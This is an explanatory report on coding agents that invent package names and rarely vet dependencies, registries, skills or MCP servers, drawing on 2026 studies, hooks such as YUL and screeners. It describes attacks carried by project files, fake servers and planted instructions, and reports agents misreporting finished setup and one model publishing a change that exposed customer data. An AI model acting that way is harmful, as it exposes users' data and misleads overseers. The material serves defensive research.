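| Product | Model | Component | Runs that used an invented name |
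|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | Repository | 20 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | Repository | 17 of 20 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Repository | 11 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | Repository | 10 of 20 |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Repository | 7 of 20 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | Repository | 7 of 20 |
| NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skills | 30 of 30 |
| ZeroClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skills | 28 of 30 |
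| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skills | 27 of 30 |

The figures don't allow a fair ranking of the products, because the models differ and the repository test used a single project. They are also weak evidence about skills in general, because the researchers picked skills whose names were likely to cause trouble.

Whether a coding agent searched the web first explained most of the variation between agents. In 1,381 usable answers, Cursor CLI was right 93.4 percent of the time when it had searched and 0.9 percent when it hadn't. The agents chose when to search, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that searching helped. Cursor CLI made no errors on the recent projects with Claude Opus 4.5, but its average error rate was 71.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which searched in only 31 percent of runs. One project shared its name with others,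 and the agents often picked the wrong one even after a search.

The user's wording also mattered. When told to copy a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99 percent of runs and was wrong in 12 percent. When asked to print the command for copying it, the model searched in 2 percent of runs and was wrong in 98 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, searched more often when asked to print the command, so a user cannot guess which phrasing suits which model.

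Mistakes in choosing skills have a different cause. ClawHub gives every skill a title for people to read and a separate identifier for installation, and assistants often guess the identifier from the title. This happens even with popular skills. In 40 runs across four models, Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw to install Skill Vetter, a tool for checking other skills and the second most downloaded skill on the marketplace. It never installed the right skill, and in 38 runs it chose the same wrong identifier. The researchers blame this partly on ClawHub's own installation guide, which the assistant reads with every request.

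### Why seven models got Celery right

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* describes an experiment that seems to contradict this. It gave agents a project that used Celery, a popular Python package for running background jobs, without naming the package in the project's instructions. All seven models identified the right name in every run, and none requested an invented one.

Celery is an easy case, though. It is well known, so its name probably appeared many times in the models' training data. The project's code also mentioned it, under the same name the registry uses. A model has much less to go on when someone asks for a project from last year and gives only half its address. The same explanation fits the 0.9 percent error rate for famous old repositories and the low rates for packages, since most programming questions call for well-known packages.

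Models can name famous packages, so a test with one of them doesn't show how an agent will do with an obscure package. The firm's agent would probably name a real PDF package, because several have been popular for years. It would be much more likely to invent a package name if the owner asked for invoices in a format that the tax authority introduced after the model was trained.

### Predictable in kind

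Nobody can predict which name an agent will invent on a given day. Churilov compared the names that each pair of models invented and found that, on average, only about 22 percent of the pair's combined names appeared on both lists. For some recent repositories, a single model gave as many as 91 different answers to the same question.

The kind of error is much easier to predict than the individual case. An agent that names a new or obscure component from memory will often get it wrong, though less often if it looks the name up first. Sometimes even the exact answer is predictable. In 26 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project that Spira and colleagues tested, one answer made up more than half of the responses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, found that ten models also converged on the same small set of risky releases. Knowing the kind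 of error is enough reason to put a safeguard in place, even without knowing which agent will make it or when.

The harm from an invented name is harder to predict than the invention itself, because it usually depends on someone else having registered that name. In Churilov's figures, this had happened to about one invented name in a hundred. But anyone who decides whether an agent must check names before using them can know that the agent will sometimes invent one. Whether the law expects them to act on that knowledge depends on the duty of care.

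Spira and colleagues reported their findings to several of the companies involved in early 2026. GitHub replied that the risk came from the behaviour of models and agents, and that people are meant to be able to create repositories under unused names. OpenClaw's maintainers pointed to the trusted operator who installs the skill. Anthropic answered that its programme for security reports excludes invented names and that the agents were other companies' products. Such programmes have narrow rules about what earns a reward, so these replies aren't denials of responsibility. Google filed a bug with its product team, Cline's makers said they would consider warnings, and ClawHub agreed that the risk was real and began to consider reserving the most likely wrong names. The owner of the small firm received no report, and she may never have heard that a model can invent a package.

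## Vetting: what a check before installation must establish

Vetting, or checking a component before the agent adopts it, has to establish more than that the component exists. Looking up a package's name would stop an agent from requesting a package that does not exist, but the lookup would succeed if someone had published a malicious package under an invented name, and the agent could still install it.

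### Three properties

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, a study published in July 2026, tested how well coding agents vet packages. It names three properties that every package must have for an installation to be secure:

- **Authentic:** the package comes from a trusted source, not from a server that an attacker controls.
- **Intended:** it is the package the project needs, not another one with a similar name.
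- **Safe:** the requested version has no publicly known, unpatched vulnerability.

To check the source of its PDF package, the firm's agent has to find out which registry the install command will contact. This is normally npm, but a setting in the website's files can redirect the command to a different registry. A contractor may have added that setting for a good reason, so the agent also has to judge whether the other registry is trustworthy.

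Checking that the package is the intended one is harder in this example, because the owner asked for invoices and had no package in mind. The agent can only compare the registry entry with the task and what it remembers about the package. If it remembers a popular PDF library but finds a two-week-old entry with few downloads, it probably has the wrong name.

Checking the version takes one query to a vulnerability database and hardly any judgement, but a version that passes today may fail next month.

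The same questions apply to newer components such as MCP servers and agents. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package security problems for AI agents*, describes the first malicious MCP server found in real use, an npm package that imitated the email service Postmark and secretly copied every email to an attacker. The package came from the genuine registry, but Postmark had not published it, so a check of the source has to cover the publisher too. Nesbitt also warns that an attacker can register a fake agent by copying the description of a real one. Versions are harder to check when a tool server runs on someone else's computer, because its operator can change the code without a new installation.

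The three properties are a minimum. OpenSSF's *Concise Guide for Evaluating Open Source Software* (2025), a checklist for human developers, includes all three, but it starts with whether the project needs the dependency at all. It also covers whether anyone still maintains the package and whether the code shows signs of malice. The last check matters when an attacker takes over a genuine package. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package, which had more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours. The name and registry were correct, and a vulnerability database can list a bad version only after someone has noticed it.

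### How the study tested agents

The researchers wrote twelve small Python projects and put one trap in each project's ordinary files. Six projects contained misleading package names, and three sent the agent to an untrusted source. Of the remaining three, one specified a vulnerable version, one had a configuration file that redirected downloads, and one had an error message with an instruction to install an unrelated package. One of the untrusted sources came in two forms, a registry on the user's machine and one at a public web address.

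Nine pairings of harness and model received the projects, with a request to set up the project, install its dependencies and check that it loaded. The request did not mention security. Each pairing attempted most scenarios ten times, but for the vulnerable versions and four of the name scenarios it made 30 attempts spread over ten packages.

A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided the trap or flagged it before installing anything. The researchers judged this mainly by what was on the machine afterward, not by what the agent reported. In the four larger name scenarios, issuing the command to install the wrong name counted as a failure even if the agent immediately corrected itself. When tested on a few clean projects, the agents raised no false alarms.

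Under this scoring, an agent gets credit for avoiding a poisoned package even if it didn't check for one. When a project's second registry offered a poisoned version of a common package, some agents avoided it by splitting the installation into separate commands. According to the researchers, they did this to prevent version conflicts, not because they suspected anything.

### What the agents caught and missed

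The table gives combined results for the four larger name scenarios and for all the tests in which the project's files led to an untrusted source.

| Harness | Model | Misleading names caught (of 120) | Untrusted sources caught (of 50) | Vulnerable versions declined (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 120 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 106 | 10 | 0 |
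| Copilot CLI | Claude Opus 4.8 | 120 | 33 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 115 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.5 | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.3-codex | 119 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4-mini | 120 | 5 | 0 |
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 74 | 2 | 0 |

Agents caught 92 percent of the misleading names. They almost never fell for an obvious misspelling, but they did worse when the false name differed from the real one only by a hyphen or a dot. Cursor installed a package with such a name in 28 of 30 runs. Haiku caught more false names than Sonnet in the same harness, so a more capable model was not always safer. A large number of errors did not make the agents more likely to notice a problem either. When one file listed 377 misspelled packages, three pairings of model and harness caught the problem in all ten runs and three never caught it.

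Untrusted sources were a much bigger problem. Opus in Claude Code caught every one, but the other eight pairings together caught 27 percent. The researchers suspect that models have read many security warnings about misspelled names, while extra registries are routine in companies and seldom malicious. If so, an agent cannot treat every unfamiliar registry as a threat, and someone has to tell it which ones to trust. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, recommends trusted registries for outside components and lists of approved tools, as TechInformed reported.

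Before Opus refused the registry on the user's own machine, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. It found that the code would collect passwords and keys and send them elsewhere. In a failed run, Sonnet reported that the setup was complete without opening the package.

Reading code is safer than running it to see what happens. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, describes an agent that grew suspicious of a program that came with a skill. The agent tried the program on copied files in a folder it called a sandbox, but the folder did not confine the program, which left ten junk files in the real project.

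No pairing ever declined a vulnerable version, although the models could describe the same vulnerabilities when asked directly. Feng and colleagues found that unsafe dependencies were the hardest of their nine kinds of risk for current models. In one of their tests, Opus 4.8 restored an old version of a package and confirmed that it worked, but did not check whether it met the project's security requirements.

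All nine pairings refused the package that the error message suggested, in every run. The agents evidently reject instructions in a program's output, but they follow similar instructions in a project's own files.

Even authentic instructions from a reputable company are weak evidence that the component they name can be trusted, because the company may not control it. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers scanned 6,214 websites of large companies and defence contractors for files written to guide AI agents. On 120 of the sites, these files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more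 followed from large companies and startups. Records from the machines showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved.

Agents also rarely check evidence that a component is genuine. Some projects publish a digital signature, a signed record of how the software was built, a list of its components or a statement of their official channels. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, added such evidence to copies of six research projects and asked agents to install them. The agents opened any of it before installing in only nine of 1,920 trials, some of which had no added evidence. They never ran a command to verify it, so they could not have noticed that some signatures came from the wrong issuer. In a further 194 trials with newer models, agents opened evidence before installing in only one. The most expensive of these models, Claude Fable 5,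 opened none in 50 trials.

The user had given Shan's agents a copy of the software and asked them to install it, so they could reasonably have assumed that the user had already established where it came from. The firm's agent had picked its package itself, so it could not assume this.

None of these results show that agents vet worse than people do. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* had no human comparison group, and it cites related research suggesting that people also miss untrusted sources and vulnerable versions. In *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), 77 percent of the developers surveyed named vulnerable dependencies as a threat, compared with 40 percent for lookalike names. Agents handle lookalike names well, which fewer developers worry about, but developers who worry about vulnerabilities may not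 check for them.

### The same model in a different harness

Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted registry on the user's machine in all ten runs in Claude Code. To test whether the model alone explained this result, the researchers gave it an identical project in GitHub's Copilot CLI, where it caught the registry in only 9 of 30 runs. If the harness made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 9,000 experiments.

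The result reversed with a different model and a registry at a public web address. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught this registry in none of ten runs in Claude Code and in all ten in Copilot CLI, so neither harness is safer in every case.

The researchers attribute the first result to a pause before each command in Claude Code, which gives the model a chance to act on its suspicions. They attribute the second to Copilot CLI's standing instructions, which stress security and seem to make models more cautious about unknown web addresses. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment swapped whole harnesses, so it cannot show which feature made the difference. Shan compared two harnesses that differed only in whether they included an approval step before each command. Agents opened the evidence of origin in 3 of 960 trials with the approval step and in 6 of 960 without it. A script granted every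 request, so the comparison does not measure what a human reviewer would have added. Agents also opened the evidence so rarely that the harness had little room to make a difference.

Another weakness of the first result is that some of the 21 failures in Copilot CLI were, by the researchers' own reasoning, understandable mistakes. When they tested the effect of security instructions, they excluded their results for the local registry because an agent can reasonably take it for an ordinary development tool. The difference was even larger for the public registry, which is a cleaner test.

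Other benchmarks have found similar effects. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) hid malicious instructions in the material that agents handled during everyday tasks, some of which involved installing skills and plugins. The model GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim in 54.7 percent of runs in one harness and 12.6 percent in another. Feng and colleagues counted the tasks on which an agent did harm at least once in four attempts, excluding tasks whose harmless version the agent could not reliably complete. GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4 percent of tasks in a minimal harness and 77.0 percent in Codex. These tests covered many risks besides bad components, and Feng and colleagues switched off the approval steps in Claude Code and Codex, so the rates may not apply to stricter settings.

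Feng and colleagues also found that a harness can weaken a model's caution. The standing instructions in the Codex harness urge the model to keep going until it has completed the task. In one run, the model Kimi K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but it concluded that the instructions ruled out asking for confirmation and published the change. In another run with the same harness, it interpreted the instructions differently and stopped.

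Feng and colleagues found that the harness made less difference to weaker models, which did harm on most tasks in every harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured task completion, not safety. They found that swapping the harness changed about as many results as running the same harness again, except in particular pairings. A harness can therefore greatly affect safety while hardly changing how well the agent works, and the owner might notice no difference between two harnesses until one installed something harmful.

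A deployer who wants to know how well an agent vets packages needs results for the exact combination of model and harness she uses. She can infer little from the model's good score in another harness. Because the model and harness both control the vetting, it is also harder to say who is to blame for a failure.

### Why a warning after installation is too late

In the four larger name scenarios, agents issued a command to install a false name in 91 cases and flagged the problem afterwards in 68 of them. The researchers counted all 91 as failures because a malicious package can run its code during installation or when the project first loads it. If the PDF package has already copied the customer list, a warning helps the owner respond to the theft but does not prevent it.

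A late warning about a vulnerable version is more useful. The flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, so the owner may have time to install a corrected version. After installing vulnerable versions, Opus identified the flaw in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. In the other seven pairings of model and coding tool, the agent never mentioned a flaw. The warnings from Opus still do not count as vetting, because the agent had already installed the package and left the owner to fix the problem.

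npm's decision to stop running install scripts by default came after these tests, which date from June 2026. A warning about an npm package can now arrive after installation and still be in time, provided nobody has used the package. That is unlikely to help the owner much, since her agent starts the website to test the invoice button as soon as it has written the code.

Whether a user is warned about a vulnerable package can depend on the installer. The researchers told Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable packages in each of three programming languages. npm prints a security report after installing. Opus passed the warning on in all 20 cases, while GPT-5.5 did so once. The usual installers for Python and Rust print no such report, and neither model mentioned any vulnerabilities when using them.

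A security review requested after installation can also reveal a problem. In one test, Sonnet installed a malicious package from an untrusted registry in all ten runs. When the user then casually asked for a security review, Sonnet found the package every time and recommended removing it. The model could do the check but didn't do it when it could have prevented harm.

### What security instructions change

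If the model already has the knowledge, telling it to use that knowledge might be enough. The researchers tried three increasingly specific instructions on the three GPT models in Codex. The first was to be careful about security, the second to verify names and sources, and the third to flag any source other than the official registry. Each instruction had 15 runs, five per model.

| Instruction | Hidden untrusted source caught | Vulnerable version declined |
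|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Be careful about security | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Verify names and sources | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Flag any unofficial source | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The instructions helped a great deal with sources but didn't help with versions, which none of the instructions mentioned. The gain for sources may be somewhat smaller than measured, because the same models caught the source trap in 9 of 30 runs of the main experiment without any instruction.

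When instructed to check every version against known vulnerabilities, Sonnet declined a vulnerable package in all ten runs, compared with two of ten without the instruction. This test used a different model and only one package, so it does not establish how reliable the instruction would be in general.

The owner could therefore improve her agent's vetting by adding a few sentences to its instructions, but she would need to know that untrusted sources and vulnerable versions are separate problems. Telling the agent only to "be careful" would leave her exposed to vulnerable versions, and probably to most untrusted sources too. Training the agent or blocking outdated versions might protect her even if she didn't know the difference.

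### An automatic check

The researchers also built a check that does not depend on the model's attention. It is a program of about 400 lines that plugs into Claude Code and examines each command to install a Python package before the command runs. It applies seven tests:

1. Is the name suspiciously close to that of a popular package?
2. Does the package exist in the official registry?
3. Did its first release appear less than 30 days ago?
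4. Does the command use an untrusted source?
5. Do the files it refers to contain a hidden source or a vulnerable version?
6. Does the command change the installer's configuration?
7. Does a vulnerability database list the requested version, and has someone released a fix?

If the command fails any test, the program blocks it and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then correct the command or ask the user. The last test ignores vulnerabilities without a fix, since the agent could not avoid them by choosing another version.

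The researchers tried the check on eleven of their twelve scenarios, and it caught ten. It missed the package suggested by an error message, because the package was real and its registry entry showed nothing suspicious. The agents had refused that package in every run because they could see where the suggestion came from. The check also caught the vulnerable versions that no agent had declined. Opus in Claude Code caught ten of the eleven without the check, so using both would have caught all eleven.

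However, the researchers designed the check with these scenarios in mind. The score shows that a simple program can catch problems of these kinds before any code runs, but not how often it would catch a new one. The researchers also did not test the check against an attacker who knew its rules and tried to get around them. In a test for false alarms, the check's name and source tests flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. It would probably flag new and obscure packages more often.

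The check also looks only at commands using Python's usual installer, so it can miss packages that an agent adds directly to the project's manifest. The researchers say a finished product should check every package about to be installed. For the firm's website, someone would also have to adapt the check to npm.

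## Whether agents can be trained or forced to vet

An agent may install a bad package because it can't check packages, or because it can but doesn't. There is good evidence that agents can check them. Developers could train agents to do so unprompted, though there is little evidence so far that this training works. They could also use a program outside the model to check every package, whatever the agent does. Such programs work well, but only for the few rules that someone has written into them.

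### Knowing how to vet

In one case from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, an agent installed "tdqm", a misspelling of the Python package tqdm. When the researchers later asked whether it had verified the package, it gave a full account of the checks it had skipped.

Much older models showed a similar gap. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) asked four models whether each name in a mix of real and invented ones was a valid Python package. Three of the four were right more than 75 percent of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. A model can therefore recommend a package it would reject if asked. But its judgement can't replace a registry lookup, which is always right about whether a name exists.

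### Training models to stop inventing names

The same study, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large measurement of invented package names. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code that named 2.23 million packages, 19.7 percent of which did not exist. The rate was 5.2 percent for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7 percent for open models. The researchers also repeated 500 requests that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43 percent of cases and never came back in 39 percent.

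They then tried three ways to lower the rate at which two small open models invented package names. They added the names of relevant real packages to each request, asked the models to check their own suggestions and try again, and trained the models further on 560,000 earlier answers with the invented names removed.

| Method | Invented names, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented names, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
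| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Adding real package names to the request | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Asking the model to check itself | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Further training worked best at getting the models to name real packages, but it made them worse at programming. On a standard test, the share of problems that DeepSeek Coder solved at the first attempt fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6 to 16.4 percent. A firm would be unlikely to accept a drop as large as DeepSeek Coder's.

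More recent work has largely avoided this drawback. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only a small part of each model. Their method, BOUND, first finds the five components that most affect whether the model prefers an invented package name to a real one. It then trains a small add-on to those components, aiming to make real names more likely and invented names less likely without changing the model's other behaviour.

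Tests of BOUND on three open models used requests that usually led to invented names. After training on 50 such requests, the share of invented names on new ones fell from 44.2 to 15.3 percent. The models' scores on the programming test changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The benefit was smaller on other tasks. The rate fell by 34 percent when the models wrote install commands and by only 12.8 percent when they wrote whole programs, which is closer to what a coding agent does.

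The experiment also shows that a low rate of invented names can be misleading. After ordinary further training, Llama 3.1 invented no names in its install commands, but only because it had stopped naming packages. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of BOUND that rewards real names, the share of answers with at least one real package fell from 82 to 15 percent. Training a model only to avoid bad packages may therefore teach it not to name any.

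Giving a model real package names at the time of the request requires no training. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this lowered the average rate of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7 to 11.5 percent. According to *YUL*, however, it helped in only 18 of that study's 32 combinations of model and programming language.

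All of this work teaches models which package names exist. Liu and colleagues count a package as valid if it is on PyPI and had a release before the model's training data ends, so a malicious package could pass. Vetting also requires the agent to inspect a package before installing it, and training would have to reward that habit.

### What training rewards

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An agent tends to learn to vet only if vetting improves its score.

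*MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that gives an attempt full marks or none, depending only on the result. In one kind of task, the agent must fix a bug in a software project and pass hidden tests. Over 60 rounds of training, a small open model's success rate rose from about 11 to about 43 percent. Its attempts also became more than twice as long, because it learned to investigate more before changing the code. Rewarding results can therefore teach a kind of care when that care helps the agent pass the tests, but vetting usually doesn't help. Each attempt runs in its own isolated environment, and the hidden tests could still pass even if a package stole every password there.

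Richer scoring does not necessarily cover vetting either. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026), a model judges whether the agent fulfilled the task, chose appropriate tools, gave them correct inputs and based its answer on what they returned. A tool can be appropriate for making PDFs and still come from a malicious publisher. *SEARL* (2026) rewards an agent for creating new tools and for tool calls that run successfully, but calls to a malicious tool can also run successfully. Some rewards discourage checking. *MATCH* (2026) lists one that penalises extra tool calls, and looking up a package in a registry is an extra call.

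These are research systems, and the companies behind the leading agents do not publish their full training rewards. But a simple calculation shows why any reward for finished tasks may not teach agents to vet what they install.

**An illustration with made-up numbers.** Suppose a finished task earns 1 point. Checking a component costs 0.01 points in extra time and tool calls, a bad component turns up in one task in 1,000, and the check catches 90 percent of them. Let L be the number of points that training deducts when the agent adopts a bad component. Checking raises the average score only if the deductions it avoids are worth more than it costs:

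0.001 × 0.9 × L > 0.01, so L > 0.01 / 0.0009 ≈ 11.1

Training therefore favours checking only if it penalises a bad adoption at more than about 11 times the reward for the whole task. If a bad component only made the task fail, the penalty L would be 1 point, and the check would prevent an average loss of 0.0009 points but deduct 0.01. If the check also rejected one good component in 100, and the agent lost the full point each time, the penalty would have to exceed about 22 points.

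Developers can change these numbers. If they plant a bad component in one practice task in ten, a penalty of just over 0.11 is enough, before counting false alarms. The agent might then become too suspicious in ordinary work, where bad components are much rarer. If checking doesn't reduce the agent's reward, as may be the case when only the result counts, training doesn't discourage checking but gives the agent no reason to learn it.

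### Rewarding caution

Several projects in 2026 added safety to the reward. *SafeMCP* (2026) comes closest to vetting. Its model must filter unsafe tools out of a list, and it loses points for leaving an unsafe tool in or removing a safe one. The model gets partial credit because, under all-or-nothing scoring, missing one unsafe tool would be scored as badly as missing them all.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by scoring each attempt against a checklist covering the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gave them, its reply to the user and its helpfulness. Programs check nearly all the items, such as whether the agent called a required tool. The Qwen3-8B model's average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, while its score for ordinary tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5 percent. A second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, improved less, and simpler safety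 rewards left it unable to make tool calls. A checklist could easily include "looked up the package before installing it", but the study's benchmarks cover other risks.

Training might also help with late warnings. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, train agents to decide when to stop for a written safety check before they act. A judge model compares pairs of attempts at the same task and picks the safer one, so an agent that refuses at once ranks above one that follows a planted instruction and stops halfway. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 0.18 to 0.09, while Phi-4's rose from 0.06 to 0.09, but Phi-4 also refused far fewer harmless requests.

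It is especially hard to train models to refuse harmful requests that look innocent. Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained five open models to refuse attacks with no suspicious wording, such as a request to add a login key to a settings file. None of the models learned to refuse more than 47 percent of these attacks. Training alone raised refusals 1.5-fold on average. When Halloran also showed the models examples of good and bad responses with each request, refusals rose 3.7-fold. Requests to install a bad package are similar to these attacks because the install command looks like any other.

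None of these projects trained a coding agent to look up packages before installing them. Their results suggest that developers could train one to do so, but most of the models were small, and a gain in one model often did not appear in another.

### Training a separate screener

Developers can instead train a second model that only screens components. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, built one for tools that behave well during testing and do harm only later. The agent tests the tool three times, and the screener uses the record of those tests to accept or reject the agent's final action. The best version let through 4.2 percent of harmful actions and blocked 5.0 percent of harmless ones. On unfamiliar cases, the system's combined score for safety and usefulness fell from 84.2 to 56.9 out of 100.

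Screeners for skills have similar trouble. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge a skill from its main instruction file. When they set it to catch 99 percent of malicious skills, including kinds of attack it had not been trained on, it also flagged 20 to 25 percent of the harmless ones. It raised many more false alarms on skills from unfamiliar sources. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found that ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms only by missing far more malicious skills.

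The best detector in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) missed 7.0 percent of malicious skills and flagged 6.3 percent of harmless ones. Malicious skills are so rare that even these error rates would produce mostly false alarms. The paper cites an analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. If the detector's error rates held for that collection, it would catch about 146 of the 157 and wrongly flag about 6,200 others, or about 42 false alarms for each malicious skill caught. A marketplace with paid reviewers might cope with that, but the owner of a small firm would soon start ignoring the warnings.

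### YUL: forcing the newest version

An outside check avoids many of these difficulties when the rule is simple enough for an ordinary program to enforce. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm built YUL, which requires every dependency to exist and to allow the newest stable release.

YUL uses a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does. Whenever the agent tries to save a manifest or run an install command that specifies a version, YUL looks up each dependency in its registry. If the agent requests version 1.26.4 of the Python package numpy when the newest is 2.5.4, YUL blocks the change and returns a message to use 2.5.4. It also blocks any package that does not exist and any range that excludes the newest version, such as "pandas below 3" when 3.0.6 is out. The agent then tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt too.

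The researchers wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six software ecosystems, based on the most downloaded packages in each. Every task specified a feature without mentioning a dependency. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for 720 runs in all. The table omits runs in which the agent did not declare the package in question, often because it wrote the feature itself.

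| Ecosystem | Opus: outdated without YUL | DeepSeek: outdated without YUL | Opus: corrected by YUL | DeepSeek: corrected by YUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | none needed | none needed |
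| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 | none needed | none needed |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

The overall rates are much higher because of the runs with GitHub Actions, which has no install command to fetch the newest version. Both agents wrote the version from memory every time, for instance version 4 of a common component that had reached 7.0.1. Without those runs, the rates fall to about 10 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek. The agents made no such errors with npm, where an install command that names no version fetches the newest one. The agent in the invoice example used such a command, so YUL would not have changed the version of its PDF package.

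Agents that looked up the version did not always choose the newest release. DeepSeek twice consulted an out-of-date index. In another run it found the newest release of a database package, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Sometimes an agent had good reason to choose an older version, such as when a project had to run on an old version of Java.

YUL failed to correct five of the 96 outdated runs. In two, Opus declared the dependency in a part of the Rust manifest that YUL does not read, and in a third it kept an older version for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. DeepSeek said it suspected this in 11 runs altogether. The newest releases came out after its training, and in one run it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist".

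Opus's output never showed this suspicion, and the researchers attribute that to the harness. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and the model's standing instructions are to treat such messages as the user's own. OpenCode presents the same text as an error from the tool that writes files. An outside check can block a bad change, but the model still has to make a good one, and a model that has learned to distrust unexpected instructions may also distrust the check's messages. Harness makers therefore need to tell the model where those messages come from.

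The 93 and 96 percent figures measure how often a run ended on the newest version, which is not necessarily safe. Most outdated versions may be harmless, since the Purdue study found known vulnerabilities in only about 2.5 percent of the versions agents chose. YUL blocks names that nobody has registered but, like any lookup, would accept an invented name that an attacker had registered. When the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, the agent obeyed and YUL blocked the change.

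### TRUSTDESC: descriptions from the code

YUL has no effect on an agent that picks a tool because of a misleading description. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing the publisher's description with a new one written from the code.

Their system first finds the parts of the code that a tool actually uses. A language model then describes what those parts do. The system withholds the programmers' comments from the model and shortens long names in the code, since a publisher could hide advertising in either. Finally, the system runs the tool on test tasks and deletes any claim that proves false. With an inexpensive model, each description took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents.

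The researchers tested 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. Agents given the new descriptions completed 4.3 percent more tasks on average than agents given the originals. When the researchers had agents choose between the tools and worse copies, agents picked copies with one main function disabled 18.8 percent of the time, copies with two disabled 14.5 percent of the time, and copies without security checks 41.6 percent of the time. An accurate description evidently helps an agent notice that a tool can't do something, but helps much less when the tool does the job unsafely.

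Ye and colleagues assume that attackers usually lie in the description and leave the code unchanged. But the fake Postmark server's code copied every email to the attacker. A faithful description might mention the copying, though the agent would still have to treat it as a reason to refuse. The method also needs the source code, which the operator of a remote tool server may not share.

### When the newest version is the dangerous one

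YUL's rule can fail when the newest release of a genuine package is malicious, as in the LiteLLM attack of 2026. If an agent with an outdated memory had asked for the last clean version during the few hours of that attack, YUL would have blocked that version and recommended the malicious one.

Many teams guard against this by waiting a few days before installing a new release, which is called a cooldown. A firm that waited even a day would probably have escaped the LiteLLM attack. The age test in the automatic check from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* would not have flagged LiteLLM, an established package, because it measures age from a package's first release, not from its latest version.

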